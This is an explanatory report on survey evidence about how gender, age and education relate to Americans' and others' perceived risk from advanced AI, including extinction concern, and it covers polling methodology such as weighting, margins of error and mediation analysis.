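# Gender, age and education gaps in perceived risk from advanced AI

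## What do surveys measure when they ask about AI risk?

On most survey questions about artificial intelligence (AI), women are warier than men. Views also differ by age and between people with and without university degrees, but the direction of those differences depends on the question. Public opinion about AI has drawn more attention as researchers, companies and governments argue over whether advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, could escape human control and kill everyone. Most of the survey evidence comes from the United States.

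A gap is the difference between two groups' answers to the same question, measured in percentage points or points on a rating scale. Its size depends heavily on the question. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens how they felt about AI and, separately, what they thought was most likely to cause human extinction. Men were about twice as likely as women to feel positive about AI (34% against 16%), but nearly equal shares named AI among the most likely causes of extinction (16% of men and 17% of women).

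### Five kinds of question

The broadest questions measure general AI attitude, a person's overall view of the technology. In August 2025, YouGov asked, "In general, how positive or negative do you feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?" People can answer "very negative" for reasons unrelated to extinction. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 US adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 81% of those asked about misleading deepfakes were very or somewhat concerned about them, while 45% were concerned about AI ending humanity.

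That 45% measures extinction concern, or how worried people say they are. YouGov asked how concerned people were, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The answers ranged from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned", and people could also choose "not sure".

Extinction likelihood is how probable a person thinks human extinction is. Some surveys ask for a number. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a question that began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and also covered a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among 1,321 researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40% to 60% band when an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version before a talk on the subject.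 The slightly different wording, the use of bands instead of a written number, and the gap of more than two years may have contributed to the difference. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and existential risk, which alone could account for much of it.

YouGov's August 2025 question on extinction is a weaker measure of perceived risk. Respondents chose up to three likely causes from a list, so their answers rank AI against nuclear war, climate change and other causes. A respondent who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still choose AI, and one who gives AI a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity may leave it out because three other causes seem more likely.

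Concern and perceived likelihood are different measures, though for AI they often produce similar totals. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. For AI, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. For an act of God, the figures were 62% and 42%, so many people thought it at least somewhat likely but did not report being worried. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the reverse pattern for AI. In its survey, 1,100 people in Germany rated statements about AI ten years ahead on scales with a midpoint of zero. On average, they thought the statement "Destroys humanity" was unlikely to come true (−19.8%) but found it risky (+42.3%).

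Support for slowing or regulating AI is a judgement about policy, and it doesn't always reflect worry about extinction. In a spring 2026 YouGov survey, 75% of respondents said AI should be "much more" or "somewhat more" regulated, but only 45% of the same sample reported concern about extinction. At least 30% therefore wanted more regulation without saying they worried about extinction. They presumably had other reasons, perhaps job losses or deepfakes.

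People can also take the danger seriously and ask for little to be done about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 US registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% called extinction from AI likely, and only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters called extinction likely but did not list AI. That figure is better evidence than the two totals because it compares each person's answers to both questions. A Politico poll of 2,064 US adults in September 2026, reported by The Blaze in *Poll* (2026), shows a milder version. In that poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, 48% wanted a pause in development and 31% wanted development to continue.

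The last kind of question measures acceptance of replacement, the judgement that it is permissible or good for AI systems to take humanity's place. This is a value judgement, so a forecast is no substitute for it. Someone who regards AI as humanity's rightful heir might give extinction a high probability and report no worry. Questions that measure acceptance directly are hard to find. A related one is "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI", from the *Superintelligence survey*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, ran alongside a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. But a person can want superintelligent AI as a tool or a doctor and be horrified by it as a successor, and the respondents were volunteers. *The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) examined how people judge human extinction. Its 2,507 participants,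 who were members of the British and American public and British students, thought that human extinction needs to be prevented but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that almost wipes humanity out.

Even within one kind of question, wording can shift the result. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 28 points above YouGov's spring figure for the end of the human race. A potential threat is easier to be concerned about than extinction, and six months of news about rogue AI agents separated the two polls, so the difference alone doesn't show that fear rose. Wording can also shift answers about policy. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that very few of 2,051 US adults wanted AI stopped completely.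 Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found that 30% favoured stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

Some changes of wording make little difference, though. In April 2023 YouGov randomly assigned people one of three versions of a question on a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments given, 61% with a mention of technology leaders' fears, and 60% with those fears followed by critics' replies. In the same poll YouGov changed how it asked about concern over extinction. It first asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, then skipped the concern question for the 10% who said this was impossible. In total, 46% were concerned, the same share as in an earlier poll of 20,810 adults.

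### How to read a gap between two groups

Most published figures on gender, age and education come from crosstabs, which are tables that split a poll's answers by group without adjusting for other differences between the groups. Pollsters first weight the sample, counting some respondents more than others so that the totals match the population. YouGov, which recruits through an opt-in panel, surveyed 488 men and 640 women in August 2025. It corrected this and other imbalances by weighting on gender, age, race, education, region, past vote and party. The weights ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted nearly a hundred times as much as the least.

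Weighting can only correct for traits the pollster has measured. If people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, weighting will not remove the difference, which matters especially for questions about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) reduces this problem by recruiting its panel through random sampling of home addresses, which gives nearly every US adult some chance of selection.

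Unequal weights also make a poll less precise. This loss is usually measured by the design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance of an estimate. When the weights average one, the design effect is roughly one plus the square of their standard deviation. YouGov's weights had a standard deviation of 0.851, which gives 1 + 0.851² ≈ 1.72, so its 1,128 respondents carry about as much information as 654 equally weighted ones. That effective sample size gives a margin of error of ±3.8 points, which matches the one YouGov published. A design effect of this size is fairly ordinary. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports 1.67 for its survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026.

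The ±3.8 points apply to a single percentage for the whole sample. A gap needs a wider margin, because each group is smaller than the sample and both groups' errors enter the difference. For two groups with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, and a design effect $D$, the 95% interval extends on either side of the observed gap by

$$1.96\sqrt{D\left(\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}\right)}.$$

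There were 293 respondents under 30 and 216 aged 65 or over. Three comparisons from the August 2025 poll then come out as follows.

| Answer | Groups | Gap | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | Women 17%, men 16% | 1 point | ±5.7 | −4.7 to 6.7 |
| Felt positive about AI | Men 34%, women 16% | 18 points | ±6.7 | 11.3 to 24.7 |
| Named AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | Under 30 21%, 65 and over 11% | 10 points | ±8.2 | 1.8 to 18.2 |

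The gender gap in general attitude is far too large for sampling error to explain. The poll found no sign of a gender gap on extinction, but this doesn't show that men and women agree. The result is consistent with women being almost seven points more likely than men to name AI, or men being almost five points more likely than women. The age gap is only just statistically distinguishable from zero.

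The interval for the age gap barely excludes zero, and it is approximate because the calculation applies the whole sample's design effect to each subgroup. Weights may vary more among the young than among the old, and a design effect above about 2.55 in the two age groups would widen the interval enough to include zero. The published percentages are also rounded, which can move a gap by up to a point. A full set of crosstabs contains hundreds of comparisons, and about one in twenty would look significant at this level even if no groups differed, so an age gap this close to zero needs confirmation from a second poll.

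"Don't know" answers distort the gaps between groups, and the margin of error doesn't account for this. Suppose 30% of one group answer "don't know" and 60% of the rest are worried. The published share of worried people is then 42%. In a second group, 10% answer "don't know" and half of the rest are worried, so the published share is 45%. The first group looks less worried than the second, even though worry is more common among its members who have an opinion.

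Real polls contain milder cases. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 46% of Americans without a college degree and 43% of graduates were concerned about AI ending humanity, a gap of three points. But 22% of non-graduates were unsure, against 10% of graduates. Without the unsure, the shares become 59% and 47%, and the gap grows to about twelve points. Neither version is the correct one, since leaving out the unsure assumes they would have split like everyone else, and nobody knows whether they would. The same problem can affect gender gaps. When YouGov asked in August 2025 whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, 22% of women and 15% of men answered "don't know". Only about 2% gave no answer to Quinnipiac's question on human survival, which is another reason to be careful when comparing its 73% with YouGov's 45%.

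Crosstabs can also mix the effects of different traits. American women live longer than American men, so the column for women contains more people over 65. If older people answer differently, part of the apparent gender gap is an age gap. Weighting doesn't remove this effect, because the real population has the same imbalance. To separate the two gaps, researchers fit a statistical model that predicts each person's answer from gender, age, education and other traits together. The difference that remains between men and women when the other traits are held fixed is the adjusted gap. A researcher who asks whether gender itself matters needs this figure, but a politician who wants to know how women will react to a proposal needs the plain crosstab.

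### What an explanation of a gap has to show

Women might worry more about AI because they are more risk-averse, meaning more inclined to prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with an equal or higher average payoff. Risk aversion would then be a mediator, a trait through which group membership affects worry. This explanation requires that men and women differ in risk aversion, that risk aversion predicts worry about AI among people of the same gender, and that the gender gap in worry shrinks when a statistical model holds risk aversion fixed. Many plausible explanations meet the first condition but have never been tested against the other two.

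The standard formula splits the gap in two:

$$\text{total gap} = \text{direct part} + a \times b.$$

Here $a$ is the difference between the groups on the trait, and $b$ is the difference in worry associated with one more unit of the trait within a group. The direct part is the gap that remains with the trait held fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women score half a point higher than men on a five-point scale of risk aversion, and that each extra point is associated with six more points on a 100-point scale of worry. Then $a \times b$ is 3. If the total gap is 5, risk aversion accounts for three fifths of it and the direct part is 2. The two parts add up exactly to the total gap in linear models fitted to the same respondents, but only approximately in the models usually used for yes-or-no answers.

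The product can also be negative. The gap then widens when the model holds the trait fixed, because the trait had been offsetting part of it. Two mediators with opposite effects can cancel out and leave a total gap near zero, so the one-point gender gap on extinction in the August 2025 poll does not rule out sizeable underlying influences.

This arithmetic does not prove causation, and the estimate of $b$ is its weakest part. In a single survey, $b$ comes from comparing different people at one moment, so the influence may run the other way. People who are afraid of AI may avoid using it, which would make their unfamiliarity a result of the fear rather than a cause. A third trait can also produce the link. For example, an anxious temperament might make someone both turn down gambles and fear AI, and the effect of anxiety would then be counted as an effect of risk aversion. Crude measurement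 usually causes the opposite error, because a single vague question about risk-taking measures the trait badly and leaves too much of the gap in the direct part. An experiment that changed the trait for a random half of the participants would give a better estimate of $b$. That is feasible for familiarity with AI, since researchers can give people a chatbot for a month, but much harder for a lifelong disposition towards risk.

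## How consistently do women report more worry about AI than men?

In the United States, women give warier answers than men to nearly every general question about AI. The gap is usually five to fifteen points and appears across pollsters, sampling methods and wordings. It is less regular in other countries, and it shrinks or disappears on some narrower questions. Much of the gap comes from women being far less likely than men to be enthusiastic about AI, as they are only slightly more likely to feel very negative about it.

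### Recent American surveys

The longest run of comparable figures comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In the latest round (22 to 28 June 2026), 52% of 3,488 US adults were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks those answers down by age but not by gender, so the latest comparison of men and women on this question is from a year earlier.

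In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) reported on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults. Among women, 55% were more concerned than excited about AI and 8% were more excited than concerned, compared with 45% and 13% of men. The ten-point gap in concern is about three times its margin of sampling error.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), asking what impact they thought AI would have over the next 20 years. Men were twice as likely as women to expect a positive impact on society (22% against 11%) and less likely to expect a negative one (36% against 43%). Men were almost evenly split about the impact on themselves (29% positive, 27% negative), while women were about twice as likely to expect a negative impact as a positive one (33% against 17%). Women were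 also more likely than men to say that AI was advancing too quickly (68% against 58%).

A second pollster, Blue Rose Research, which studies the messages that raise support for Democrats, found a more optimistic public and a similar gender gap. Its report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* includes a survey of 8,559 people from online panels, dated 22 to 25 January 2026. The survey asked whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence". Among women, 40% were optimistic and 43% pessimistic, compared with 48% and 39% among men.

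The table shows these results alongside those from an earlier, August 2024 Pew survey reported in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* and from two questions in the August 2025 poll in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Poll | Question | Favourable: men, women | Gap | Unfavourable: men, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | More excited or more concerned | 15%, 7% | 8 | 46%, 55% | 9 |
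| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | More excited or more concerned | 13%, 8% | 5 | 45%, 55% | 10 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Feel positive or negative | 34%, 16% | 18 | 35%, 43% | 8 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Benefits or drawbacks outweigh | 33%, 17% | 16 | 31%, 40% | 9 |
| Blue Rose Research, January 2026 | Optimistic or pessimistic | 48%, 40% | 8 | 39%, 43% | 4 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Impact on society | 22%, 11% | 11 | 36%, 43% | 7 |
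| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Impact on you personally | 29%, 17% | 12 | 27%, 33% | 6 |

These polls differ widely on how optimistic the public is. In January 2026, 44% of Blue Rose Research's respondents called themselves optimistic. A few weeks later, only 16% of Pew Research Center's respondents expected a positive impact on society. Part of the difference is probably due to Pew offering the answer "equally positive and negative", which 31% chose. The gender gap depends much less on which answers a poll offers. In every row, women gave fewer favourable answers and more unfavourable ones than men.

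### Less enthusiasm or more fear?

In five of the seven rows, the gap is wider for favourable answers than for unfavourable ones. The YouGov poll gives the most detail on this because it separates strong feelings from mild ones:

| Feeling about AI | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 9% | 2% |
| Fairly positive | 25% | 14% |
| Neither | 29% | 37% |
| Fairly negative | 16% | 23% |
| Very negative | 19% | 20% |
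| Don't know | 3% | 4% |

Men were more than four times as likely as women to feel very positive, but the two groups were almost equally likely to feel very negative. Women were more likely than men to choose the middle of the scale or the mildly negative answer.

Men's views were more spread out than women's and included a group of enthusiasts with very few female counterparts. Among people who gave an opinion, 35% of men and 17% of women felt positive, while 19% of men and 21% of women felt very negative. A gap at one end of a scale can be an accident of where the answer options fall, but a uniform shift in attitudes describes this difference poorly. If attitudes followed a bell curve, and the women's curve were the same as the men's but shifted towards the negative end, a shift large enough to produce the gap in positive views would put about 39% of women in the very negative group. Sampling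 error could hide a real difference of several points between women and men in that group, but not one that large.

Other questions in the same poll fit this reading, though less well. Men were three times as likely as women to say that AI's benefits greatly outweigh its drawbacks (12% against 4%), while 18% of men and 21% of women said the drawbacks greatly outweigh the benefits. On healthcare and medicine, 17% of men and 7% of women thought AI had already had a very positive effect, while 12% of men and 16% of women thought the effect had been very negative.

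Pew's June 2025 poll seems to point the other way, with a gender gap of ten points on concern and five on excitement, but its question asks people to compare the two feelings, so it can't separate greater concern from less excitement. If a man and a woman both put their concern at five out of ten, but his excitement is five and hers is three, he will answer "equally concerned and excited" and she will answer "more concerned than excited". The poll then records her as the more concerned of the two, although their concern is the same. She would also give that answer if her concern were seven and her excitement five.

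Questions that ask only about concern are a better test. In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked people how concerned they were about particular harms, such as job losses, impersonation, biased decisions and inaccurate information, and reported the shares who were "extremely" or "very" concerned. Most differences between men and women in the general public were minimal. Pew singled out one exception, the loss of human connection, which highly concerned 63% of women and 52% of men. If strong fear of AI were much more common among women, there should have been large gaps across the list.

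Some evidence suggests that women reject AI more firmly than men. Kennedy and colleagues reported that 31% of women and 22% of men would not let AI assist them at all with day-to-day activities. This nine-point gap is larger than the six-point gap in willingness to accept a lot of help (10% of women and 16% of men). But someone can turn down an AI assistant because it seems useless or annoying, so refusal is an uncertain measure of fear.

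Some men who don't worry about AI may doubt that it will matter much, rather than expect good things from it. In the same survey, 26% of men and 17% of women said that people had made AI a bigger deal than it really is.

Overall, the American evidence suggests that women's lower enthusiasm for AI explains more of the gap than their higher rate of strong fear. This conclusion relies heavily on one YouGov poll, because most of the other published figures combine "very" and "somewhat" responses.

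### Does the gap remain after adjustment?

All the figures so far come from crosstabs, so differences in age, education or income between men and women could account for part of the gap. A study by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning, adjusted for these and other traits. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes the study, which recruited 403 people in the United States through the online platform Positly in October 2025.

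Participants rated 16 concerns, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). From the most to the least worrying on average, the concerns were:

- misinformation, scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job losses;
- concentration of power, autonomous weapons, ceding control to AI, and ideological bias;
- plagiarism, discrimination, inequality, and people secretly using AI;
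- superintelligence, low-quality AI content, relationships with AI, and the suffering of AI systems themselves.

People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This justified averaging each person's 16 ratings into one score for overall concern. The median score was 2.63.

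Travis M. then fitted a regression, a model that predicts the score from several traits at once. The traits were gender, age, education, self-rated knowledge of AI, three measures of political outlook, social class, household income, how urban or rural a person's area was, religiosity and spirituality. Being a woman still predicted more concern, with a coefficient of 0.25 (p = 0.008). Spirituality was the only other trait whose effect was both statistically significant and more than negligible.

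The coefficient appears to be in points on the scale, so that women scored a quarter of a point higher than men with the same other traits. The published figures support that reading. A quarter of participants scored 2 or less, which, together with the median, suggests a standard deviation of about 0.93. If the 403 participants were split about evenly by gender, the standard error of the gap would then be roughly

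$$\frac{2\times 0.93}{\sqrt{403}} \approx 0.093,$$

and 0.25 divided by 0.093 is 2.7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. That is almost exactly the published one.

An adjusted gap of a quarter of a point is real but modest. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen woman would be more concerned than a randomly chosen man with the same other traits about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. All twelve traits in the model, including gender, together explained only 8% of the variation in Americans' concern about AI.

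The gap is small on each individual concern. Being a woman correlated above 0.15, the study's threshold for reporting a correlation, with only two of the 16 concerns, autonomous weapons and inequality (both 0.17). Superintelligence, whose longer description mentioned the possible end of all life on earth, was not one of them. Small differences on many items can still produce a detectable difference in the average, because averaging cancels much of the noise in single answers.

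The study's sample was small and came from an online recruitment platform, so it is a weaker guide than Pew's random samples to the size of the gap among all Americans. The study also tested twelve traits at once, which raises the odds that one of them would look significant by chance. A strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, and the result for gender would miss it. But that correction would be too harsh here, because years of polling had already given good reason to expect women to be more concerned. The study is best treated as support for the existing pattern. It also gives a reason to doubt that the American gap is only about enthusiasm, because participants rated concerns without being asked to weigh them against benefits.

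### Questions and countries without a gap

Some survey questions put to Americans show no gender gap. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% of men and 57% of women felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Slightly more men than women wanted more control (62% against 60%), but the difference is well within sampling error. These questions are about control, and feeling powerless over a technology is different from disliking it.

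The gap in concern is less consistent outside the United States. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers a 2025 survey in 25 countries that asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited. In the United Kingdom, 47% of women and 32% of men were more concerned, a 15-point gap that is one and a half times the American gap from June 2025. But Pew found women more concerned than men in only "some countries". Older people were more concerned than younger people in most countries, and less educated people were more concerned than more educated people in about half.

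A country without a reported gap may still have a small one, because in a national sample of about a thousand people, a difference between men and women of less than roughly six percentage points could plausibly be due to sampling error. The gap in excitement may also be more widespread than the gap in concern. According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), which summarised the same survey, men across the globe were more likely than women to be excited about AI. This would fit the American pattern, in which women and men differ most clearly in how often they give favourable answers.

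The clearest evidence of no gap comes from Germany. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* asked each participant to rate a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do, such as carrying out medical diagnoses or deciding about people's deaths. Participants rated how risky and how useful each one seemed, and how positive or negative it was overall. In a regression on age and gender, gender had no significant effect on perceived risk or benefit. Women's overall ratings were slightly more negative, with a standardised coefficient of 0.068, less than half the size of the one for age. With 1,100 participants, the study would almost certainly have detected a gap in perceived risk as large as the one in Clearer Thinking's much smaller American sample.

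The form of the questions may be partly responsible. Men and women differed little when German participants judged specific uses and effects of AI, and when Pew's American respondents rated specific harms. When people are asked about AI in general, men and women may have different things in mind. A man who pictures a tool that makes him more productive and a woman who pictures fake videos could give opposite answers about AI while agreeing on both the tool and the videos. This is a guess, because none of these surveys was designed to compare the gaps on general and specific questions among the same people.

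The German result is also evidence against generalizing the American finding about enthusiasm to all countries. If women everywhere saw less to gain from AI, the German women should have rated the statements as less useful than the men did, but their ratings did not differ significantly.

### Has the gap changed since 2018?

The American gap predates ChatGPT. In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), one of the first large surveys on the subject. Overall, 41% supported the development of AI, but only 35% of women did, which implies that about 47% of men did. That gap of roughly 12 points is close to the 11 and 12 points that Pew found in February 2026, though the comparison is loose because a person can support developing a technology without expecting much benefit from it.

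Pew's surveys allow closer comparisons over a shorter period. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the gap in concern went from nine points to ten. The gap in excitement fell from eight points to five, a change that sampling error and rounding could largely explain. Expectations barely moved either. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues reported from the 2024 survey that 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States. In February 2026, 22% and 11% expected a positive impact on society. In 2024, 31% of men and 18% of women thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them. In 2026, on a somewhat different question, 29% and 17% expected a positive impact on themselves.

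The gap has held roughly steady since 2024, and nothing suggests that it was much smaller or larger in 2018. But the gap in excitement may become harder to measure. The share of all US adults who are more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in June 2026, and as enthusiasm becomes rare among men too, the largest possible gap in percentage points shrinks.

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's yearly figures, and has stayed within two points of that level since. This is the largest recent change in American opinion, and it falls between the surveys with published gender figures. Men and women could have become more concerned at different speeds during that year and still ended up about as far apart as before.

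## Does the gender gap persist when the question is human extinction?

The gap mostly disappears. In the few surveys that allow a comparison, men and women give similar answers about whether AI will end humanity, even though women are more negative about AI in general. The evidence is limited and comes mainly from an American survey in 2023, a British study in 2024 and YouGov's August 2025 list of threats, on which men and women named AI about equally often. None of the three measured how worried people were about extinction, so women may still worry more than men about an outcome both consider equally likely.

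### The polls of 2026

Pollsters asked Americans several new questions about extinction in 2026, but published accounts of the results focus on totals and political differences. The London firm Public First ran one of these polls for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 US adults thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The newspaper reported concern across gender groups but gave no figures for men and women. A day later, Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that the breakdown by gender was still unknown and that Politico had not replied to a request for demographic details.

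A very large gender gap can exist even when there is concern "across gender groups." If 51% of men and 75% of women saw at least a moderate risk, both groups would have a majority and the total would still be 63%.

Only paying subscribers to the magazine The Argument can see the full crosstabs of its May and June 2026 poll. Jain's public summary gives only the overall result, that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely. A sample that large could detect a gender gap of little more than three points, before adjusting for weighting, so the crosstabs would be more informative than most.

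In September, most Americans told CBS News that they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is a milder fear than extinction. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked that month about a potential threat to human survival. Its summary groups all adults together: 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

Six months earlier, the same pollster had found a wide gender gap on a more general question. The Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 US adults from 19 to 23 March 2026 and asked how concerned they were about AI. Among women, 44% were very concerned and 43% somewhat concerned, compared with 32% and 41% of men, a gap of around 14 points when the two answers are combined. If fear of extinction were simply part of this general concern, the question about human survival should produce a similar gap.

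The March poll also weakens the case that American women differ from men mainly in being less enthusiastic about AI. Quinnipiac found that 40% of men and 31% of women were very or somewhat excited, a nine-point gap that is no larger than the 12-point gap in strong concern. YouGov's spring 2026 poll, which let people choose several words for their feelings about advances in AI, found a similar pattern. More women than men chose "scared" (27% against 19%) and "overwhelmed" (20% against 8%), while more men chose "hopeful" (28% against 19%) and "excited" (20% against 13%).

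Political differences between women and men could create a gender gap in concern about extinction even if gender itself made no difference. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Suppose the share of liberals were 10 points higher among women than men, the share of conservatives were 10 points lower, and the two groups were otherwise alike. Concern would then have been 0.3 points lower among women than men in 2023 and 1.7 points higher in 2026, a two-point shift that is too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

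### The American survey of 2023

The most detailed comparison comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders. In April 2023 it surveyed 2,444 US adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Such a sample doesn't match the population, so the researchers adjusted the results using multilevel regression and poststratification. They estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place, then predicted the answers for each combination of these traits and averaged the predictions, weighted by each combination's share of US adults.

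The survey covered seven topics:

| Topic | Result for all adults | Gender difference the researchers described |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing some AI research | 51% in favour, 25% opposed | Men more opposed |
| A federal regulator for AI | 70% in favour, 21% opposed | Women more in favour |
| More good or more harm from AI | 48% more good, 31% more harm | Women more negative and more neutral |
| AI becoming more intelligent than people | 67% at least moderately likely | Women more sceptical |
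| Single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% named AI | Men's choices resembled Republicans', women's resembled Democrats' |
| Worry about AI in daily life | 28% a fair amount or more | None |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely | None |

The researchers described a gender difference on five of the seven topics, but not on worry or extinction likelihood. They found that worry varied little between demographic groups, apart from slight differences by education and income. The only demographic difference they noted on extinction was that older people were less inclined to think it at all likely.

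A missing comment on gender is weaker evidence than a published figure, and a gap of two or three points could have gone unmentioned. But researchers who commented on gender five times would probably have mentioned a large gap. For example, if women had been one and a half times as likely as men to expect extinction within 50 years, about 26% of women and 18% of men would have expected it.

The survey also asked about extinction within ten years, but the answers are of little use for comparing women and men because only 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely. With the same ratio between women and men, the figures would have been about 11% for women and 7% for men, a gap of less than four points.

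The result on worry is harder to explain, because women did not worry more than men even though they were more negative about the balance of good and harm from AI. In the same survey, expecting more harm than good was the strongest predictor of worry, ahead of expecting extinction and of expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. One possible reason is that the question asked how much people worried in their daily lives, and 72% answered "only a little" or "not at all". Someone can have a low opinion of AI and seldom think about it. The question also covered all of AI's negative effects, so the answers don't measure worry about extinction in particular.

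Quinnipiac's 14-point gap in general concern, measured three years later, is compatible with this. People can tell an interviewer that AI concerns them without worrying about it every day. The gap may also have grown since April 2023, because much of the news about AI came after that.

### Support for a pause

The gender gap was much clearer when Rethink Priorities asked about a pause on some kinds of AI research. Respondents were told that some technology leaders had recently signed an open letter proposing the pause and that others disagreed. Men were about 1.5 times as likely as women to oppose the pause. Since 25% of all adults were opposed, this implies that roughly 30% of men and 20% of women opposed it. Supporters still outnumbered opponents in every group the researchers examined, including men.

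The survey suggests that men may be more likely than women to oppose a pause because they are more optimistic about AI, rather than because women are more afraid of extinction. Men were more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm, and people who expected this were especially likely to oppose a pause, even in a statistical model that controlled for sex. The researchers did not report whether the gender gap in opposition shrank once they held expectations of good and harm fixed, so this explanation is only partly tested.

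People who expected extinction within 50 years were also more likely to support a pause. But if men and women were about equally likely to expect this, that belief can't explain why they differed over a pause.

Support for regulation is another reason not to treat policy views as a measure of fear. In 2023, women were more likely than men to want a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 76% of both men and women wanted AI to be more regulated, and 50% of women and 47% of men wanted it "much more" regulated. Yet in the same poll, 50% of women and 40% of men expected AI's effects on society to be negative. The two questions about regulation are too different to show that the gap closed between 2023 and 2026, but the 2026 poll shows that men can be less pessimistic about AI than women and still want as much regulation.

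### What British people name without a list

A second study by Rethink Priorities used an open-ended question to avoid suggesting AI to people. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, 1,452 adults in Great Britain typed in three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. Mentions of robots counted as AI.

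After weighting, about 9% of respondents named AI. Far more named climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). In a model that controlled for age, ethnicity, education and vote at the 2024 general election, men were more likely than women to name nuclear weapons and less likely to name climate change. Men also tended to name AI more often, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

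If anything, this adjusted gap runs in the opposite direction from the gap in general attitudes. In Pew's 2025 survey, British women were 15 percentage points more likely than men to be more concerned than excited about AI. If that concern came from a fear of extinction, women should have thought of AI more readily than men when asked what might end humanity.

But the study measured which threats come to mind first, and few people think of AI. When YouGov offered AI as an option on a list in 2023, about 17% chose it. The researchers suggested that the difference may arise because people find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or because they think of it but feel silly writing it down. If men and women differ in either respect, the unprompted answers would misrepresent the gap in what they believe.

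The sample was also small for such a rare answer. With about 726 men and 726 women, and 9% naming AI, the margin of error on the gap is around three points before accounting for weighting. A gap of 10% among men and 8% among women would be indistinguishable from no gap.

### Why would the gap shrink?

The answer depends partly on whether the question asks people to choose between threats. A group that is more afraid of every threat can still choose the same ones as a less fearful group, because both may rank the threats in the same order. Suppose a man rates his fear of nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI at 7, 6, 5 and 3 out of ten, and a woman rates hers at 9, 8, 7 and 5. She is more afraid of AI than he is, but if a pollster asks each of them for the three most likely causes of extinction, neither will name AI.

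Lists can also create differences between groups. Rethink Priorities found that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, and suggested that this was because they seldom named climate change and so had a choice left over. The same could be true of men, who named climate change less often than women. But men also named nuclear weapons more often, which would use up that choice.

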